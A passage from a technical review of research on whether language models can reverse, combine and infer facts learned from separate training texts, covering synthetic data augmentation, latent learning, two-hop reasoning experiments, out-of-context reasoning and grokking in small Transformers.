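The model could draw many of these conclusions from its prompt, so Lampinen and colleagues had it write them down and then fine-tuned it on both the conclusions and the original text. They used a local and a global instruction. For the local instruction, they asked the model to rephrase and reverse a single sentence. For the global one, they put the whole training set in the prompt, followed by one document, and asked the model for everything it could infer from that document given the others.

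With the Norvik Glass pair, the local instruction could produce "Tromsø is home to Norvik Glass". The global instruction could produce "Ilse Brandt's employer is based in Tromsø", even if the two facts came from different documents. Fine-tuning on this second sentence teaches the model the answer to the two-hop question as a single fact.

This brought accuracy on the celebrity reversals close to 100 per cent, and on many of the hierarchy tests the fine-tuned model did better than the model with the data in its prompt. It also improved answers about facts that were only rephrased. When the kinds of augmentation were tested separately, global augmentation generally worked best on the hierarchy tests. Categories known only by their parent remained difficult.

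Attention reversed and combined the facts when the model wrote the new sentences, and the gradient steps stored those sentences. So the success does not mean that fine-tuning had become better at reversing or combining facts. The local instruction even contained worked examples of reversals, one of the things the tests measured.

Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, had already applied a similar idea to real text. They took 265 articles and short books, totaling 1.3 million tokens, from a reading-comprehension test. In their method, EntiGraph, a language model is prompted to list the people, places and concepts in a document. It is then prompted with the document again and two or three items from the list, and describes how those items are related. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 455 million tokens this way, about 350 per source token. Yang and colleagues then trained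 the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on the generated text.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers to 4,609 questions with four options each. The models reasoned in writing before they answered.

| Llama 3 8B | No articles in the prompt | Retrieved passages in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 39.49 | 60.35 |
| After training on EntiGraph text | 56.22 | 62.60 |

Training raised accuracy by 16.73 points and retrieval by 20.86, so training gave about 80 per cent of the benefit of having the passages in the prompt. Training on the original articles lowered accuracy below 39.49 per cent. Training on paraphrases helped, but the benefit grew slowly as paraphrases were added, and Yang and colleagues stopped at 38 million tokens.

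With the right article in the prompt, GPT-4 Turbo answered questions much more accurately than Llama, the model it taught (86.09 per cent correct against 60.35). Some of the benefit may therefore come from GPT-4's interpretation of the articles rather than from rearranging their contents. Lampinen and colleagues avoided this difficulty in principle, because they asked whether a model's own inferences from context could improve its fine-tuning.

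Yang and colleagues also model mathematically why rewriting helps when it adds no information. Their model has V entities, and the source text directly relates each ordered pair with probability λ/V, so each entity has about λ outgoing relations. The language model memorises the pairs it trains on and infers nothing else. Each round of generation picks an ordered pair (x, y) at random and looks for a chain of known relations from x to y. If there is one, the generated text links x directly to every entity on the chain. For Ilse Brandt and Tromsø, the chain goes through Norvik Glass, so the new text contains the pair (Ilse Brandt, Tromsø).

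The chance that a particular pair is still missing after t rounds is about

(1 − k / (V(V − 1)))ᵗ

where k is the number of choices of (x, y) that would add it. Pairs that lie on many chains have a high k and arrive early, and the rest come slowly. Accuracy therefore rises quickly at first and then levels off once every pair joined by some chain is present. With λ = 3 and a very large number of entities, that limit is about 88 per cent of all pairs.

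A curve of this form fits the measured accuracies closely, but it has several adjustable parameters, so the fit is weak evidence for the mechanism. The experiments also do not test the assumption that the model infers nothing from separate facts.

Unlike this model, the real EntiGraph reads one document at a time, so for the Norvik Glass pair, it won't write the sentence that links Ilse Brandt to Tromsø if the staff page never mentions the city. With Lampinen's global instruction, a language model can write that sentence because all the documents are in its context. Yang and colleagues give an example in which the trained model compares two articles that no generated text had combined, but the model wrote a long answer there and could recall each article separately.

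Results from 2026 don't settle which kind of generated text is best. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) presents the EntiGraph experiment again, with the same 80 per cent figure, so it is not an independent replication. Kim and colleagues did find that plain rephrasings helped, but they measured how well models predicted new web text, which does not require recalling particular facts.

### Latent learning

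In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) propose a general explanation for these failures. The term comes from experiments in the 1920s and later, in which rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze and ignored the food and water. When they were hungry later, they went straight to the food, so they had learned where it was before they had any use for it. Lampinen and colleagues argue that gradient training mostly fails to produce this kind of learning. In their account, it stores information in the form the training task required, and a later task can use that information only if it resembles the training task or shares strong associations with it.

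Their clearest test uses 4,096 codebooks, each of which assigns an output symbol to each of 40 input symbols. For every codebook, a small Transformer trained on the full definition, 64 exercises in which it encoded a string with the definition in the context window, and 64 exercises without the definition. In some codebooks, certain input symbols appeared in the definition but never in an exercise.

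Afterwards the model could recite the definitions, including those of the unpractised symbols. It could encode strings of practised symbols from memory, but it could encode strings of unpractised symbols only if the definition was in the prompt. When it had to encode those from memory, its accuracy was close to zero.

Reversal produced the same result. The training data had 20,000 facts about 1,000 entities, and all but 200 also appeared in reverse. An eighth of the examples contained a fact and its reverse together. The model still failed to reverse the remaining 200 facts. These models were trained from scratch, so the failure is not limited to fine-tuning.

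Lampinen and colleagues then added earlier training examples to the context of each new example. At least one was relevant, and there were usually some irrelevant ones too. They call this oracle retrieval because the experimenters choose the examples, knowing which are relevant. The models were given retrieved examples during both training and testing, but were not trained to predict the retrieved text. With retrieval, they did very well on the unpractised symbols and the missing reversals.

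The benefit came from the content of the retrieved example, not from the additional text. Irrelevant examples in the context did not improve performance on the reversals, and neither did much larger batches without retrieval.

But retrieval worked well only if the ordinary training examples had given the model practice in using context. When Lampinen and colleagues removed the examples that contained a fact and its reverse together, accuracy with retrieval fell to about 12 per cent on reversals. On codebooks, it was about 6 per cent without the exercises that included a definition. These models still had relevant text in their context throughout training, but perhaps they had little need to learn to read it because they could answer most training items from memory.

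This finding means that putting two related texts in one training example can teach a model to use one text to interpret the other, even if it does little to store the link between them. The reversal results alone would not suggest this benefit. Shi and colleagues' pretraining experiments fit this view, since grouping related documents greatly improved their model's use of articles in the prompt but not its memory.

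Retrieval helped less in richer settings. In a version of the invented hierarchy with 1,100 entities, even the model without retrieval did fairly well on reversals when it could rely on associations. When Lampinen and colleagues used wrong answer options with similar associations, both models did worse and the advantage of retrieval became clearer, though it stayed modest. They attribute the modest advantage to a lack of examples from which the model could learn to use its context.

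They also trained agents to find objects in simulated mazes. Each maze had 15 objects that served as goals in training and 5 that the agent passed but never had to find. With retrieval, agents found those 5 significantly more often, but still far less often than the practised goals. Unlike a reversal, which takes one step, using an old route to plan a new one takes many.

But some evidence suggests that models can combine facts learned from separate documents. Lampinen and colleagues cite work in which models were trained on separate documents saying that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German and that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. When asked to answer as Latent's AI, the models sometimes replied in German. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that associations between the words could explain this, and note that success rates in such studies are usually low. They present the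 limits of latent learning as a tendency and leave open exactly where those limits lie.

### What the repairs cost

Before training, someone has to anticipate the questions and decide which rephrasings, reversals and combinations to generate. Facts that the generated text doesn't combine stay separate. Covering every combination soon becomes impractical, because 1,000 entities form about half a million pairs and 166 million groups of three. Lampinen's global instruction also needs at least part of the training set to fit in the context window. But once trained on the generated text, the model needs no additional text when it answers.

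Retrieval leaves that decision until the question arrives, but the system must then find the right text. The latent-learning experiments avoid this problem by design. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the top eight results included a passage from the right article for 99.63 per cent of questions, but there were only 265 articles and each question named the one it was about. The question about Ilse Brandt's employer is harder because it doesn't mention Norvik Glass. A search for her name should find the staff page, but the system would have to read that page before it could search for the company. Retrieved text also takes up space in the context window, and it made sequences four to eight times as long in the latent-learning experiments on text and symbols.

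The EntiGraph results show that retrieval and training can work together, but retrieval added only 6.4 points after the training, compared with 20.9 before it.

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) changed the training objective in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*. They trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once with the word order reversed but names kept intact. The models became much better at recalling facts in the reverse direction, but the method doubles the number of training tokens. It also addresses only the direction of a fact, and the reversed text does not state the conclusion that follows from two facts.

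### From fine-tuning to pretraining

These fine-tuning experiments differ greatly from pretraining. Berglund and colleagues used 30 isolated facts in each group, and they chose fine-tuning because pretraining was too expensive. In ordinary text, well-known facts appear hundreds or thousands of times, in both directions and alongside related facts. The partial reversals in Lampinen's hierarchy suggest that related facts help, so reversing well-known facts is probably easier than the failures on isolated, invented facts suggest.

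Some evidence comes from pretraining. Berglund and colleagues cite a study by Grosse and colleagues that estimated how much individual training examples influence the output of models with up to 52 billion parameters. Examples that stated a fact in the same order as the question had far more influence than examples that stated it in reverse. The estimates rely on approximations, and the models are private. Golovneva and colleagues argue that the reversal curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens because most facts are rare, and a rare fact may never appear in both orders.

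The experiments show fairly well what happens to a fact that a model has seen in only one form, but not how many facts in a pretraining corpus are like that. Other researchers have located every mention of particular entities in the training text of the open models GPT-J and BLOOM, and Berglund and colleagues suggest that the same records could be used to pick out facts that occur in only one direction.

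## Two facts taught separately: when fine-tuned models combine them

Fine-tuned models can fail at questions like "In which city is Ilse Brandt's employer based?", even though the reversal curse does not affect such questions. Balesni and colleagues found these failures with invented facts about marriages and birthplaces, but they also found conditions in which models succeed. Other researchers have shown models drawing conclusions from thousands of separate training examples. Comparing these experiments gives some idea of what a model needs to connect facts from different texts.

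### Two invented facts

Balesni and colleagues invented 693 triplets, each consisting of a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's city of birth. In one, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in Showing. Each triplet gives four types of question and answer: whom Russ married, where Hay was born, where Russ's spouse was born, answered with the steps written out, and the same question answered immediately with the city. They used templates to produce 30 paraphrases of each type.

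For 450 of the triplets, the training data contained all four types, including 13,500 examples of immediate two-hop answers. For the other 243, it contained only the marriage and the birthplace, in separate training examples, and the two-hop questions were kept for testing. Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on the resulting 68,580 question-and-answer pairs.

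Other features of the test made it easier too. Each prompt included 20 worked examples about other people, and Llama and Qwen could output only names from the list of possible answers. Even so, the models did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately, although they knew the individual facts and could combine them when they wrote out the steps. GPT-4o did worse than the smaller GPT-4o-mini when writing out the steps.

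The loss gives stronger evidence than the accuracy. Throughout training, Llama and Qwen had about the same loss on the correct city as on a city from another test question. So training had not made the right answer even slightly more probable, and the reversal experiments found much the same for names. Removing the written-out steps from the training data made the models worse at step-by-step answers, but no mixture of data raised immediate answers above chance.

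The models may have learned less from the 450 demonstrations than their number suggests, because a model can memorise each answer as a fact about Russ without joining two facts. Balesni and colleagues note that in earlier work on small Transformers, the ratio of two-hop to single facts determined whether a model learned to join facts or memorised the answers. In their data the ratio was fixed, with each spouse appearing in two single facts and at most one two-hop fact. All four models date from 2024, so the best current models may not fail in the same way.

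### Two attempts to help the network

A Transformer's layers run in a fixed order, so after retrieving Hay, the network can look up Hay's birthplace only if that fact is stored in a later layer than the marriage. If each fact were stored in a random layer, about half the pairs would be in the right order, and accuracy should have been near 50 per cent. Storage order alone therefore could not explain a failure this complete.

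Balesni and colleagues tested whether Llama could combine the facts better if it stored the first in earlier layers than the second. They trained only layers 0 to 12 on the marriages, then only layers 12 to 24 on the birthplaces, then all layers on the two-hop answers, and ran the sequence twice. The loss on immediate answers fell slightly but stayed close to chance. Training in stages also made the model worse at recalling single facts, which makes this a less clean test of storage order.

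In another experiment, they added a loss term that rewarded the network for representing the spouse in the output of layer 10 of 32, at the words "Russ's spouse". One version rewarded a vector from which the final layer would predict the token "Hay". The other rewarded a vector close to the input embedding of "Hay". Neither version improved the immediate answers.

The added loss fell to zero on the training questions but stayed near chance on the test questions. The network had apparently memorised which vector to produce for each training question. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if the network did retrieve the right spouse for an unfamiliar question.

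### Both facts in one document or one prompt

The models could answer immediately once the two facts shared a training example. Balesni and colleagues always put the marriage and the birthplace in one document, in that order, and kept everything else the same. Llama then answered some of the held-out two-hop questions correctly. It also answered some questions correctly without fine-tuning, when the prompt contained the two facts among facts from ten other triplets.

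This result is more direct evidence about immediate answers than the packing experiments of Prato and colleagues, where the models wrote out the articles before answering. But the model may not be joining two facts. If "Russ" comes before the city name "Showing" in the same document, training rewards the model for predicting the city from Russ's name. The two-hop question then needs only one lookup, because the weights already link Russ to Showing. Balesni and colleagues suggest this explanation for their own result.

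The content between the two facts mattered more than the distance between them. Sentences about Russ's height and the couple's love of climbing did little harm. Facts about three other couples lowered accuracy, and facts about ten others reduced it to chance, although the loss stayed better than chance. That loss is weak evidence of reasoning, because a model that merely associated each name with all the cities in its document would also have a better loss than chance.

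### One invented fact and one known fact

The models also did better when only one of the facts was new. Balesni and colleagues made 17 small datasets that linked fictional people to real things, such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala". They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on about 20 of these facts at a time and asked about properties of the real thing, such as who created the language. Llama had to recall this second fact from pretraining.

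Llama recalled more than 99 per cent of the new facts and about 65 per cent of the real ones. Without writing out any steps, it answered about 20 per cent of the two-hop questions, though this varied widely between subjects. It was unlikely to answer correctly when it could not recall the real fact, so it succeeded on roughly a third of the questions for which it could recall both facts. No pretraining text could have linked Nadia Hassan-Virtanen to the creator of Scala, so the model must have combined information from separate training examples.

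Balesni and colleagues adapted this design from *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024). Feng and colleagues also tested the opposite arrangement. In one dataset, the new fact comes first in the chain. The model learns that John Doe lives in Tokyo and has to say which language people in his city speak. In the other, the new fact comes second. The model learns that John Doe is the mayor of Tokyo and has to name the mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji temple.

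They scored OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model, by where it ranked the correct answer among all the possible answers in the dataset. The best rank is 0, and random guessing averages about 9.5. They also repeated the fine-tuning with some layers frozen, so only the remaining layers could store the new fact.

| Frozen layers | Rank of the two-hop answer, new fact first | Rank of the two-hop answer, new fact second |
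|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All (no fine-tuning) | 9.25 | 9.50 |

In the first three rows, OLMo had learned the new fact perfectly (rank 0.00), but how it could use the fact depended on which layers stored it. The fact has to be in the early and middle layers for OLMo to use it at the start of a chain, and in the late layers for OLMo to use it at the end. Ordinary fine-tuning changes both sets of layers, so OLMo does well in both columns of the top row.

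A low rank is easier to achieve than a correct free-text answer, so these results don't conflict with the 20 per cent that Balesni and colleagues found. Feng and colleagues also report that the effect appeared only at certain learning rates.

### The bridge entity as an output and as an input

Balesni and colleagues suggest that models fail to combine two invented facts because the bridge entity plays a different role in each. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the model to produce a vector that gives the token "Hay" a high score. Training on "Hay was born in Showing" attaches the birthplace to the vectors that arise when the model reads "Hay" as input. To answer the two-hop question immediately, the model has to use its output from the marriage fact as the input for the birthplace fact.

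The vector the network retrieves for "Hay" may be quite different from the one it uses when it reads "Hay". If the two are nearly orthogonal, their dot product is close to zero and the stored birthplace contributes almost nothing. Chain of thought avoids this because the model writes "Hay" and then reads it as an ordinary token.

This account alone does not explain why a model can combine an invented fact with a known one. The model learns from the same kind of fine-tuning that someone's favourite language is Scala, so it should also have learned Scala only as something to output. Balesni and colleagues call the result surprising and do not explain it. Scala may appear so often in pretraining, both as an answer and as a subject, that the network already has closely matching vectors for the two roles, whereas Hay, as a person, had appeared in only one fact in each role.

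Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tested the output-and-input account by changing facts about real people. In a typical case, a model learns that someone is now a citizen of Japan and must then name the head of state of that person's country. Three fine-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters recalled at least 97 per cent of the new facts but answered only about 30 per cent of such questions. In a quarter to a half of the errors, the model answered with the bridge entity ("Japan") instead of the head of state.

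Shi then replaced the model's vector for "the person's country" with the one the original model computes for "Japan" in a neutral sentence. For Qwen 2.5, accuracy on a fill-in-the-blank form of the questions rose from 21–28 per cent, depending on the fine-tuning method, to about 55 per cent. The fine-tuned model therefore still contained the knowledge about Japan but had not computed a vector that could retrieve it.

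Adding a loss term that moves the vector in this direction during fine-tuning raised Qwen's score on the two-hop questions from 30 to 71 per cent. The original model scored 54 per cent on the same kind of question about the unchanged facts. The two loss terms that Balesni and colleagues had tried gave scores of 26 and 29 per cent. According to Shi, they failed because the next lookup needs the vector that the network computes after reading the word, but their targets were the word to be output and the word as it enters the first layer.

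These results support the output-and-input account when the bridge is a well-known entity. They don't test a bridge like Hay, for which the original model has no useful vector to copy.

Some evidence on new bridges comes from *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (Lin, Chen and Xu, 2025), which trained small models of GPT-2's design from scratch on chains of symbols that correspond to "Ilse Brandt → Norvik Glass" and "Norvik Glass → Tromsø". The models failed on all the two-hop questions. The researchers also took the vector a model computed for the answer to the employer question and substituted it for "Norvik Glass" in the location question. The model could not find the city, as the output-and-input account predicts.

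They then added examples of the form "Norvik Glass → Norvik Glass", which contain no new information. In the simplest dataset, models of several designs now answered nearly all the two-hop questions correctly. When only some of the bridge entities had such examples, accuracy was close to the proportion of bridge entities that had them. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of relations per person grew from one to nine.

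The explanation is the one that Ma and colleagues gave for reversal. In this table, each number is the weight that links something in the question to a possible answer:

| | "Ilse Brandt" in the question | "Norvik Glass" in the question |
|---|---|---|
| Answer "Norvik Glass" | 1 | 1 |
| Answer "Tromsø" | x | 1 |

The employer fact sets the upper-left entry, the location fact sets the lower-right one, and the added example sets the upper-right one. No training example sets the lower-left entry, x, which links Ilse Brandt to Tromsø. Gradient descent favours the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm. The norm is about 2.24 when x is 0 and 2 when x is 1, so training should create the link. Without the added example, a matrix with zeros in both the upper-right and lower-left entries also has a norm of 2, so gradient descent has no preference for creating the link.

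*Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves a related result for a simplified model and dataset, where training leads to perfect two-hop answers if and only if it includes such examples.

Lin and colleagues call the solution a shortcut because the trained weights link Ilse Brandt directly to Tromsø and the network never looks up the employer. This still counts as combining information from separate training examples, but it happens during training rather than when someone asks the question.

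It is unclear how much this explains about large models. Llama could surely repeat the word "Hay" before Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned it, and they trained it on "Hay" in both roles, yet it failed to combine the two facts. Lin and colleagues suggest that pretraining only partly matches the two roles to each other.

### Acting on a description learned elsewhere

Researchers call it out-of-context reasoning when a model uses information from its training data to respond to a prompt that doesn't contain that information or ask for it directly. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) studied this with seven fictional chatbots. The training documents described each chatbot, as in "Pangolin answers in German", but gave no examples of its answers. The test prompt named the chatbot and asked an ordinary question in English, and the model had to reply as that chatbot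 would.

After fine-tuning on 300 identical copies of each description, the largest GPT-3 model followed at most 6 per cent of the descriptions correctly, compared with 2 per cent before. Berglund and colleagues think this difference is noise. With 300 different paraphrases instead, its accuracy rose to 17 per cent, and adding examples of other chatbots' answers raised it further. Smaller models scored lower. Even small models could learn to recall the descriptions, but acting on them was harder.

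The Pangolin case resembles the Scala case because it joins a single new fact, Pangolin's description, to a skill that GPT-3 already had. Berglund and colleagues also tested a version with two new facts, which Lampinen and colleagues cite. In that version, the prompts refer to Pangolin only through its maker, Latent AI. The best model, LLaMA with 13 billion parameters, scored 9 per cent. With one of the prompts, GPT-3 models answered in German most of the time.

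This is the clearest exception to the result with two invented facts, but it is limited. There were only seven chatbots, and each fact had hundreds of paraphrases. A model would also pass the German task without using the link through Pangolin if it replied in German when playing any invented assistant.

A description can also affect later training. Berglund and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training favours those that score well. The prompt mentioned Pangolin and asked in English for a film review. A review earned 10 points for being in German and up to 1 point for being positive. A model that had already trained on Pangolin's description wrote in German 88 per cent of the time after 500 steps. An otherwise similar model that had not trained on the description never learned to earn the larger reward.

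### Inferring a hidden cause from many examples

The most impressive successes come from experiments in which no document states the fact. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between known cities and a place called "City 50337". One document gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km. The place was Paris, but no single document was enough to identify it. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, and the distances contained random error.

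Each model trained on 25,225 examples about five hidden cities: Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. When asked which city the code stood for, with no distances in the prompt and no written reasoning, the models answered correctly 56 per cent of the time. They also gave the right local food a probability of 57 per cent when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. The food question requires two hops, because the model inferred the city during fine-tuning and knew its food from pretraining.

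In their other tasks, Treutlein and colleagues hid different kinds of cause:

| Training examples | Hidden cause | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs of 19 functions with random names | The rule, such as x + 14 | GPT-3.5 could write the code for most of the simple functions, and could work backwards from an output to its input |
| Single coin flips | Whether a coin lands heads 70 or 80 per cent of the time | The probabilities that GPT-3.5 gave identified the right coin in 22 of 24 fine-tuned models |
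| Whether the sum of several unknown bits is odd or even | The value of each bit | GPT-3.5 gave the correct values an average probability of 80 per cent |

Telling the two coins apart with 90 per cent confidence requires information from at least 122 flips, so a model could not pass the coin task by recalling a few memorised examples.

Here fine-tuning worked better than putting the examples in the prompt, the opposite of what Lampinen and colleagues found for stated facts. With up to 200 examples in the prompt and no written reasoning, GPT-3.5 essentially failed on the tasks about cities, coins and bits. Fine-tuning used thousands of examples, so the comparison is uneven, but going from 10 to 200 examples in the prompt hardly helped. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the models probably infer the hidden cause during fine-tuning rather than when asked about it. They chose tasks that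 suited fine-tuning, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 when the examples were in the prompt.

In the same study, models that could often state each function correctly had only a weak ability to combine two functions they had not seen combined in training. The training data included compositions and sums of eight of the functions. For the other functions, the models were only 6 percentage points better than the baseline at composing two of them, and 20 points better at adding or subtracting them.

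### Learning which texts to rely on

Earlier training examples can also affect how much a model learns from later ones. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, replaced the names of famous people with random aliases. Some documents defined an alias, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra, and others asked questions about it, such as what xyz did. Each definition began with one of two random strings, or tags. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers in the question documents, while those with the other always named the wrong person.

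They fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on this data. Then they trained it on definitions of new aliases, without any questions. All the new definitions were true and, judging by the loss, the model learned the text equally well with either tag. Afterwards, it answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had the tag that was reliable in the first dataset. The difference was small but consistent over 20 repetitions.

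A training step on a reliable definition helps more with the questions, possibly because their gradients are more alike. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that, even before the model had trained on the new definitions, the gradient of a definition was more similar to the gradients of the questions about its alias if it had the reliable tag than if it had the unreliable one. The earlier training had therefore changed the effect of a later step on similar text.

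They also tested whether the model looks up the tag when it answers. This is unlikely, because a linear classifier could not predict from the model's internal vectors which tag had introduced an alias. The effect weakened with larger batches and almost vanished when the whole dataset formed one batch, but the model's general performance declined too. It remains unexplained why the model, when asked directly for the name behind an alias, did even better with a tag it had never seen before than with the reliable one.

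Berglund and colleagues found a similar effect in what models recall. They invented two news sources that described chatbots differently, and other documents agreed with one source more often than the other. For chatbots that appeared only in those two sources, GPT-3 gave the more reliable source's description 98 per cent of the time when that source was always right, and 92 per cent when it was right three times in four.

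### What the successes have in common

In the hidden-city task, treating City 50337 as Paris lowers the loss on thousands of training examples, so training rewards the inference. Using reliable definitions also lowers the loss on the questions that accompany them. But a model can predict "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing" perfectly without linking Russ to Showing, so training rewards that link only if some other text depends on it.

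Training that rewards the link cannot be the only route, because nothing rewarded a link between Nadia Hassan-Virtanen and the creator of Scala either. In that case, the network already had the remaining step in a form it could use. The fully invented pairs have neither advantage. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on comparing studies that used different models, amounts of data and scoring, and it has not been isolated in a single experiment.

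An experiment by Feng and colleagues shows how a usable step might arise. They assigned an animal to each city in a set and invented two relations, "dax" and "wug". If John Doe dax Tokyo, and Tokyo's animal is the tiger, then John Doe wug the tiger. They trained OLMo on both the "dax" and "wug" sentences for 80 people, then fine-tuned it on only the "dax" sentences for new people and tested whether it could infer those people's animals.

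OLMo did well on the new people if its earlier training had started with the "dax" sentences or mixed the two kinds together. It did much worse if all the "wug" sentences had come first, even though it had learned the same sentences equally well. Feng and colleagues argue that training on a conclusion teaches a model to use a fact only if the fact is already in its weights, and that otherwise the model has to memorise the conclusion separately.

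They then isolated the weight change produced by training on the conclusions after the facts, and added it to a copy of the model that had learned different cities for the same people. The mean rank of the animals that matched the new cities improved from 9.13 to 1.13. Adding the change from training on the conclusions alone gave a mean rank of 8.38. The weights had therefore stored a general step from city to animal, which still worked when the people's cities were different. The model had also memorised some of the original pairs of people and animals.

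Balesni and colleagues also gave their models conclusions, for 450 triplets, so having conclusions in the training data is not enough. Feng's new people had cities that already appeared in other people's conclusions, but in the tests with two invented facts, the held-out spouses and their birthplaces had never been part of any two-hop answer. If this difference explains the results, a model could learn to connect Ilse Brandt with Tromsø from texts that mention where other Norvik Glass employees work, even if none of those texts mentions her.

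A model's ability to recall a fact is a poor predictor of whether it can combine that fact with another. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes active facts, which support further inferences, from inert ones, which a model can only recall. Recall was a worse predictor of later generalisation than how easily a linear formula could read the fact from the model's internal vectors before fine-tuning.

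Many examples with a common theme do not guarantee that a model will draw the expected conclusion, either. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, lists several later successes, including a model that learned to give 19th-century bird names and then acted as if it were living in that century on other topics too. Terry fine-tuned one copy of Qwen 2.5 32B to favour sports teams from coastal US states and another to favour teams from the South, with about 100 examples each. Terry predicted that the coastal model would become more liberal and the Southern one more conservative. Both models' political answers changed, but in similar ways and without a clear lean in either direction. Terry suggests that the models may have learned only to express opinions, which the training examples also had in common.

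## Where a learned fact sits in the network and why the second lookup misses it

A text passes through a Transformer's layers only once, so the second fact of a two-hop question has to be available in a later layer than the first fact.

Suppose a network with eight layers stores "Ilse Brandt works for Norvik Glass" in layer 4 and "Norvik Glass is based in Tromsø" in layer 2. If a user asks where Norvik Glass is based, the company's name is in the input, so layer 2 can supply the city. If the user asks where Ilse Brandt's employer is based, only her name reaches layer 2. Layer 4 then supplies the company, but the later layers don't contain its location. The network could answer if the location were stored in layer 6 instead. It could also answer after writing "Norvik Glass" in a chain of thought, because the name would then be available to layer 2.

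Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) call this problem depth-local storage in *DiscoLoop*. It concerns which layers store a fact, whereas the theorem by Levine and colleagues concerns how much interaction a given number of layers allows. Storage location can't be the only obstacle, because Balesni and colleagues trained the two facts into layers in the right order and immediate answers hardly improved.

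Once one layer supplies the right city, the error signal for that sentence almost disappears, so ordinary training does little to store the fact in another layer.

### Two copies of the same fact

Small models trained from scratch show this most clearly, because the experimenters know every fact in the training data. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer network on an invented world of 2,000 entities, each with 20 relations to other entities, for a total of 40,000 single facts. The training data contained all of these facts and about 270,000 two-hop questions with their answers. The questions used only 95 per cent of the facts, so the network saw the other 5 per cent only as single facts.

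After about 14,000 steps, the network answered over 99 per cent of its training examples correctly. Until then, it had scored no higher than 9.2 per cent on new pairings of facts from the 95 per cent. After about 50 times as many steps, it answered nearly all of them correctly. Researchers call such late improvement grokking. On pairs of facts from the other 5 per cent, accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps.

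The improvement came sooner when the training data had more two-hop questions for each fact. With 18 per fact, the network reached 96.7 per cent on new pairings before it had finished fitting the training data. Adding more entities at the same ratio made no difference.

Wang and colleagues used two tools to find out how the network produced its answers. The logit lens takes the vector at some layer and position and passes it to the output layer as if the network ended there. This shows which token the vector would predict. The other tool, activation patching, tests whether later layers use a vector. For a prompt made of the tokens "Ilse Brandt", "works for" and "based in", it has three steps:

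1. Run the network on the prompt and record the prediction, Tromsø.
2. Run it on a similar prompt with a different answer, such as "Ilse Brandt", "studied at", "based in", and save the vectors.
3. Run the original prompt again, but replace one vector with the saved vector from the same layer and position. Let the remaining layers compute as usual.

If the prediction changes, the later layers depended on that vector. The share of prompts where this happens measures how strong the dependence is.

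In the fully trained network, the layers up to layer 5 looked up the company and stored it at the position of "works for". The layers above combined it with "based in" to look up the city. The company was already at that position before grokking, but replacing its vector had little effect on the answer. At that stage, the network had probably memorised the answers to the training questions, and it learned to look up the second fact only later. Zhang and colleagues found a similar transition at layer 5 in their eight-layer network.

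The two-step method needs a second copy of many facts in the upper layers, but it still takes less storage than memorising the answers. Memorising requires storing 40,000 facts and about 270,000 answers, while the two-step method requires at most two copies of the facts, or 80,000 items. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, favours the more compact method. The improvement came earlier with stronger weight decay, as this explanation predicts.

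It also explains the failure on the remaining 5 per cent. No training question used those facts in the second step, so answering the training questions never required a copy of them in the upper layers. The network still found the right bridge entity at layer 5 but could not look up the answer. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* likewise reports that the second lookup depends on the kinds of combination in the training questions. This fits the finding by Feng and colleagues that their model could infer conclusions about new people when those people's cities had already appeared in conclusions about others.

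The problem should not arise when a question's two lookups don't depend on each other. Wang and colleagues tested this by having a network compare two entities, for example by age. The lower layers looked up both ages at the same time, and the upper layers only compared them, so one copy of each fact was enough. This network succeeded even with facts that no training comparison had used. The tasks differ in other ways too, but the difference in results supports the idea that the problem comes from doing the lookups in sequence.

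They also made a harder version of the comparison task to test whether trained weights could do better than a long prompt. They withheld the ages, or other attributes, of a tenth of the entities and gave only some comparisons between these and other entities. To compare two entities whose attributes were withheld, a model had to find two others that connected them, among an average of about 28,200 facts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would score 33.3%.

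| Model | Where the facts were | Immediate answer | Answer after written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | About 5,400 retrieved facts in the prompt | 33.3 | 31.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | All facts in the prompt | 28.7 | 11.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | About 5,400 retrieved facts in the prompt | 37.3 | 12.0 |
| Small Transformer after grokking | In the weights | 99.3 | – |

Gemini's written reasoning often ended with the conclusion that the question had no answer. The small network had inferred most of the missing values during training, much as GPT-3.5 inferred the hidden cities, so it did not need to search when given the question.

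This result comes from models from 2024 and is weak evidence of what a current model can do with a long prompt. The comparison also favoured the small network, which had trained on the task at length, while the others saw it only in the prompt. The experiment does show that weights can combine information from many separate training examples and make the combined information available immediately.

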